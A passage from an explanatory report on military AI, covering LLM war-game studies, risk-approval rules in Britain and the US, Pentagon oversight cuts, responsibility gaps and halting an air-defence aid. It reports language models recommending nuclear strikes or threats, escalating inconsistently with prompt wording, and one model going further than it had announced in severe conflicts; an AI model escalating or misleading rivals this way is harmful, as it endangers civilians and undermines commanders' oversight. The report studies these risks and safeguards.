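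Two simpler games isolate the effect of particular conditions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games, 80 under each set of conditions, in which players could only attack or do nothing. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a country should launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that couldn't retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. Five models recommended launching in most runs, whatever the language, but the answers of others varied widely. The table shows how much prompts and scenarios affected the results.

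| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a deadline | GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% | Payne |
| Players know when the game will end | Games that end in war | 65% | 100% | Chupilkin |
| A third player joins | Games that end in war | 65% | 81% | Chupilkin |
| The model advises North Korea instead of the United States | Answers with a nuclear threat or strike | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
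| The prompt is in Japanese instead of English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 40% | 0% | Touchent |
| The prompt asks for thoughts on de-escalation | Average escalation score of a small Mistral model | 6.37 | 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |

Some of these changes could justify different advice. North Korea's position differs from that of the United States, and a country facing defeat by a deadline may have fewer options. The language of the prompt is not a good reason for different advice. In another of Touchent's tests, an instruction to do all reasoning in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93% in the same scenario.

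The last row suggests that escalation can be easy to reduce. The added instruction was fewer than 50 words long. Lowering the randomness of the model's answers also cut the escalation score, by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. But they tested one small model with ten runs for each change, and even the best versions escalated somewhat by the last day. The score also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered at once could have scored well. An instruction in a prompt is also a weak safeguard, since a hurried officer can leave it out.

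### Would a model give a real commander the same advice?

These games poorly predict how often a model would recommend force in a real crisis. In Chupilkin's game, a player did best by attacking a rival that did nothing. In Touchent's game, launching always won, and the prompt presented the crisis as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues left steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information out of their questions. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. A military tool would also have its own instructions and documents, and an officer could reject its advice.

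People escalate in war games too. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as students who had played four crisis simulations. In the simulations with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in that round, perhaps reasonably, since the crises had developed by then. The models matched 25% to 54% of the students' choices in the first round but only 16% to 33% in the second, so a model that seems to choose as a person would at the start of a crisis may not do so later. However, the study compared the models with students, not generals, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models'.

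The inconsistency is therefore more worrying than the escalation rates. A staff officer who asks a model once and gets a cautious answer doesn't know whether another run would have recommended a nuclear threat. Officers could ask several times and look at the spread of answers, but every answer would come from the same model, so agreement among them would not be independent confirmation.

Opponents might also use the same model. Payne had each model play one game against itself. The Claude game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, the Gemini game on the first and the GPT-5.2 game on the sixth. Three games are limited evidence, but they show that two sides with the same habits of reasoning don't necessarily restrain each other.

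### Keeping failures from spreading

Separating data sources is the best protection against false confirmation. Each label should carry a record of the sensor it came from, so that fusion software counts the battery's original label and the radar aircraft's copy of it as one source. That record must be kept through every step, including the language model's summary. Larwood and colleagues suggest a standard library of components that dampen particular failures, and a program that prevents double counting would be a useful addition. Two separate radars can still mistake the same decoy for a bomber, but a radio call to the pilot adds a different kind of evidence.

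Using diverse models can limit how far a failure spreads. If ten of the 20 batteries used a second model, a decoy that exploited a flaw in only one of the models would leave the other ten working. The force would have to test and maintain both models, and it should run them on the same recorded tracks to count the cases that both get wrong. If the models share most of their errors, the force would do better to spend the money on another kind of sensor.

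A pause before any irreversible step gives commanders time to break a loop between opponents. In the earlier example, both programs could switch on radars freely, but they would have to wait ten minutes and get a commander's approval before sending an aircraft across the border or launching a missile. Officers should use the pause to get new evidence. Like a minimum review time, the rule would need an exception for incoming missiles. A force might fear that a rival without such a rule would strike first during the pause.

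There is some experimental evidence that communication between rivals can help prevent war. In Chupilkin's games, allowing the players to send each other messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. But rivals can also use messages to deceive each other. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced while the conflict was mild, but often went further once it was severe.

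A hotline may help most after an accident. At least one accidental escalation occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. A prompt explanation could stop the other side from responding as if it had been attacked, particularly if the side responsible also did something visible, such as switching off the extra radars. The people at both ends of the line would need the authority to halt their own software at once, because software making one move every five seconds could make 36 moves during a three-minute call.

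## Who accepts the risk, who answers for harm and when a system is withdrawn

Every safeguard described so far takes time or staff, or reduces military effect, so somebody has to decide how many a system needs and accept the remaining risk. Somebody must also answer for the harm if that decision turns out badly, and somebody needs the authority to withdraw the system.

### Britain's approval ladder

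The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to rate the ethical risk of each use of AI on a five-level scale. Teams assume that the safeguards work when they assign the rating, which determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |
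| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases a minister |

A project can be escalated for its risk even if it costs too little to need senior approval under the ministry's ordinary rules. That makes sense for software, because a program that costs less than one missile may influence where hundreds of missiles go. The ministry gives special attention to novel or contentious uses of AI and to AI that helps deliver force. Its AI policy unit must see these projects if their risk is high enough to go to the department's top officials.

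The rating applies to a particular use of the software. If the force moved the air-defence aid from a quiet airfield to one beside a busy air corridor, it would have to reassess how people control the aid and who is responsible for it.

Each major organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper checks. Every year the organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could examine. When a system passes from its developers to the Army, the Army's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

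The ministry also requires staff to halt development or use if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a catastrophic risk. They must do so "in a safe manner", which matters for a battery under attack because switching off the aid could itself lead to deaths.

### What Britain had put into practice by October 2025

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements of the senior officers appointed by seventeen organisations. The organisations range from the three armed services to Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority had not yet begun to use AI.

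The ministry says the work is at a "formative stage". Every statement identified the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. Some technical experts were advising the senior officers on top of their normal jobs, and the ministry was still turning its general policy into instructions for particular uses. In one promising arrangement, less senior AI officers in individual units report incidents and can take problems to the senior officer.

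The summary also leaves some doubt about who owns the risk. It describes the senior officer's role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", with local project leaders managing most risks. Under JSP 936, however, the senior officer who receives a system must accept the risk of using it. An officer who does not test or certify systems must rely on other people's assurances when accepting a risk, so the approval for the air-defence aid should name both the person who vouches for the evidence and the person who accepts the risk.

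This is largely the organisations' assessment of themselves. The ministry does not say how many projects officials approved at each level, refused or halted, so we cannot tell how often the approval process has stopped a project.

### Risk acceptance in the United States

American officials classify safety risks using the levels in MIL-STD-882E. Under the acquisition rules that accompany the standard, a service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, which gives the battery's crew a say that the British system does not guarantee.

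In the earlier example, the team rated the danger to airliners "serious" when it counted per flight and "high" when it counted per year, so the choice of unit would also determine which official accepts the risk. Airline passengers have no say under either country's procedure.

### Who should decide what is tolerable?

A wider group would set the limits under a proposal by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because both problems involve many interacting causes and need an international response. The framework divides risk into four parts:

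- **Hazard** is the source of harm, such as a weapon that misidentifies targets.
- **Exposure** is who or what is within its reach, such as the airliners in a corridor.
- **Vulnerability** is what makes them easy to harm, such as an airliner's inability to defend itself.
- **Response** is whatever reduces the harm, such as a way to destroy a missile in flight.

These parts can trigger one another. The assessors then place the risk on a matrix and adjust it for the strength of their evidence. A "major" harm with a likelihood of up to 20% rates as a low risk if the evidence is strong. If the evidence is weak, the assessors can move the harm up one likelihood band, which makes the risk high. This improves on ordinary matrices because an untested weapon does not get the same rating as a well-tested one. But the lowest band is as wide as DAGR's, so a 15% chance of major harm would still be rated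 low if the evidence for it were good. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix only as a starting point.

The next step is to ask how much risk a community would tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which weighs a principle, such as protecting civilians, against a military interest:

(damage to the principle × its general importance) / (need for the weapon × general importance of the military interest)

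The higher the result, the less risk the community tolerates. Suppose an airline and an air force agree that the principle and the interest matter equally in general. If the airline rates the damage at 4 and the need at 2, its result is 2. If the air force rates them at 2 and 4, its result is 0.5. The formula shows exactly where the two disagree, but not who is right. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers themselves, partly because the numbers could seem arbitrary.

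They want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to make these judgements, though they admit that it is hard to define a global community. Until such a forum exists, they suggest inferring its values from sources such as the law of war and just war theory. Lawyers and philosophers would then be speaking for the people exposed to the risk. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military benefit, so the formula can only help with the risk of accidents.

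### The case for moving faster

Caution also has drawbacks. Blanchard and colleagues count the benefits lost to excessive regulation among the risks, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns against fielding systems too late as well as too soon. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has argued that the department has historically used too little AI.

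The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made this view its policy on 9 January 2026. In its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

The strategy therefore orders the department's AI office to arrange for forces to receive the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It does not specify who accepts the extra risk after a waiver. The AI office must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend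 largely on use and mission effects. The public text does not require anyone to measure errors or civilian harm.

The 30-day target leaves little time for trials with people. One crew working eight hours a day for 30 days could complete 2,880 five-minute trials. If the crew made no mistakes, the result would support an error rate of about 0.1%, which is ten times the battery's rate of one in 10,000 even without its operators' checks. More crews would help, but the supplier might release another model the next month.

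The argument for speed is sound for some uses. Faster warnings gave aircrews in the Iran war more time to avoid missiles, and a clumsy tool for drafting reports can improve through use without endangering lives. But the strategy makes the same judgement about everything from office work to "kill chain execution", and it gives no estimate of either risk. A force could update its office tools every month and still require full trials for software that recommends targets.

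### Fewer people to find the mistakes

The strategy also says that "failure accelerates learning". The Pentagon can learn from failures only if somebody notices them, and it has cut two groups of people who did.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's rapid development routes, according to Defense News.

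GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with too much work and, for some programmes, too little expertise. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts. The testing office hopes to offset some of the effects of the cuts by using data from suppliers' tests and early field use, and by building fault detection into software, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). That could work well for AI if enough people remain to study the data.

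The other group worked on civilian harm. Just Security explains that a 2022 plan of more than 100 actions placed specialists at military headquarters to assess it. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found progress until 2025, when officials began in effect to shut down parts of the plan. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, meetings stopped and staff left although nobody had formally decided the plan's future, and the department may be failing to follow a policy that federal law requires.

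The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the plan created, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept (2026) reported in July 2026 that the center still had nine people and that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant might help them do more, but it could repeat a targeting system's mistake if both used the same outdated records.

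The Pentagon also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. In May, the commander of the Iran campaign said that US forces could not check claims that they had hit schools and hospitals. The Intercept noted that the inspector general had pointed out that the database could be used to check such claims.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the battery destroys an airliner because the radar software swapped the airliner's track with an enemy jet's, as in the earlier scenario. Several people contributed to the loss, and each has a defence that may be true.

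| Person | What they controlled | What they could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The delay that kept old labels on the screen | The aid passed its tests, and operators were supposed to catch errors |
| Approving official | Whether the aid entered service | The safety case showed that operators caught most errors |
| Staff officer at headquarters | The number of operators | Nobody explained that the safety case depended on the old crew |
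| Operator | Confirmation of the label | The track did belong to a hostile jet at that moment |
| Commander | The order to fire | The screen showed a confirmed hostile aircraft |

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may deserve the blame for what a learning machine does if nobody could predict or control it. He called this the responsibility gap. Investigators under pressure to name somebody may still blame the last person to approve the action. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

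The table suggests that much of the gap comes from poor organisation rather than the nature of AI. The staff officer could have read the safety case before cutting the crew, and the approving official could have made the approval lapse if the crew changed. The UK Ministry of Defence also tackles the gap through organisation. It says the operator is not solely responsible, and it requires a named person to be responsible for each contributing factor, such as the accuracy of the training data. Teams must also show that dividing work between people and AI leaves no "accountability gap".

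Naming the people responsible helps only if they have the time and authority to do the job. Military staff change posts every few years, so the person responsible for the training data may have left long before an accident happens. The force should attach the duty to a post and record what each holder knew when taking over.

### What the law can and cannot do

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, however many people share the decision. If the battery's attack broke the law of war, the state would owe reparation even if no court could convict anyone. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not break the law, and then the families may depend on voluntary payments.

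Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits the battery poorly because software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly believed a label has probably not committed one either. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. It would fit better if operators knowingly approved civilian targets and their commander ignored it.

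The duty to take feasible precautions is more useful because it applies before anyone has committed a crime. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. The duty also covers defensive fire. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a crew with two minutes to act can be expected to make a twenty-second radio call, but not a crew with a missile eight seconds away. There is a good argument that the duty also applies to planners who leave a crew without the staff to make such calls, though a breach would be harder to prove against them than against the commander who fired.

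Both doctrines depend on what people knew or could have known. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains that a decision maker who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind required for a criminal conviction. A commander's failure to act is also hard to call unreasonable if nobody had collected the reports that would have revealed the danger. This gives forces an incentive to keep poor records of civilian harm, because poor records make their commanders harder to blame.

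### When an unforeseeable failure becomes foreseeable

Kwik proposes that a force keep reassessing a system after its first use. The force may be unable to foresee the first accident, but what it learns from that accident should prevent another.

Two imaginary cases illustrate the idea. In both, the force has tested the system thoroughly. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a one-month operation because a pattern on local clothing, seen from a particular angle, confuses the software. Several platoons have similar accidents, but each treats its own as a freak event. In the second, officers under pressure use a language model to help them analyse targets. Their requests are urgently worded, which makes the model's answers faster but less accurate, and many of the targets it helps to select turn out to be civilians.

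Rules usually require a new legal review when somebody changes the system or its use. Here the software did not change during the month, only people's knowledge of it. Kwik therefore wants every legal approval to be provisional, so that reviewers can revise it as soon as evidence from the field arrives.

A full review takes time, so commanders must act before it is finished. Once they know about the drone accidents, they could stop using the drones, use them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, or keep them for defence away from civilians. The reports show that something about local civilians confuses the software, so the precaution should cover all local civilians. It would be unreasonable to keep flying the drones wherever nobody seemed to be wearing distinctive clothing, because at that stage it is only a guess that the clothing causes the errors.

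The language model needs stricter treatment, and commanders should suspend it at once because they do not know why it fails. Even if engineers trace the fault to urgent wording, a list of forbidden words would be a weak fix, because the model might also react to angry or desperate language. Kwik thinks it is most prudent to retire the model and test it extensively.

Kwik presents this as best practice, not a legal obligation, and concedes that it takes time, money and staff. The examples are invented, so they do not show how many deaths the method would prevent. But the basic claim is hard to dispute, and Kwik notes that the Pentagon's law of war manual lists post-attack assessments as a feasible precaution.

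### The records this requires

Kwik calls for logs of the software's inputs and outputs, systematic tracking of civilian harm, and reports that units share with each other as well as with their superiors. The Vincennes case shows why logs matter. If the ship's computer had not recorded the airliner's altitude, investigators would have had little besides the crew's mistaken memories.

For the air-defence aid, each record should contain:

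- the radar data, the label and the version of the software;
- what the operator and commander did, and how long they took;
- any correction, including those that prevented an accident;
- what the aircraft turned out to be, and how anyone established that;
- who received the report and what they did about it.

Corrections are particularly valuable because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose the aid normally mislabels one airliner in 10,000, so each battery sees about two errors a year, and a new fault triples the rate. In the first month, a single battery would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors at all. Twenty batteries that pooled their reports would expect about ten errors instead of the usual three or four. At the normal error rate, they would see ten or more in only about one month in 400.

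Operators must be willing to report errors and able to recognise them. A crew that fears punishment will correct a wrong label without reporting it, and a crew that has stopped making its own checks will find few errors.

### Withdrawing the air-defence aid

JSP 936 requires halting a system that behaves unacceptably but leaves the details open, and a battery commander who doubts what the screen shows needs something more precise. The official who approves the aid could set the triggers for halting it in advance, for example one shot at a civilian aircraft, or ten wrong labels in a month across the force.

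The commander should be able to halt the aid without asking permission, but only the official who approved it, or someone more senior, should be able to restore it. That official may be reluctant to admit that the approval was a mistake, so an independent tester should examine the evidence before the aid is restored. Project staff may also hesitate to recommend a halt, because a suspended system would score badly on the measures used to decide funding under the Pentagon's strategy.

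Withdrawal can be partial. The battery could turn off the advice to engage but keep the display of tracks, or use the aid only when the civilian corridor is closed. But if the cause of the problem is unknown, the commander cannot be sure that the remaining functions are safe. The crew must then work by hand. In the earlier example, two operators could do that for only ten minutes at a busy time before their backlog became dangerous. An official who approves the aid without seeing the result of a shutdown test may be approving a system that the battery cannot safely turn off.
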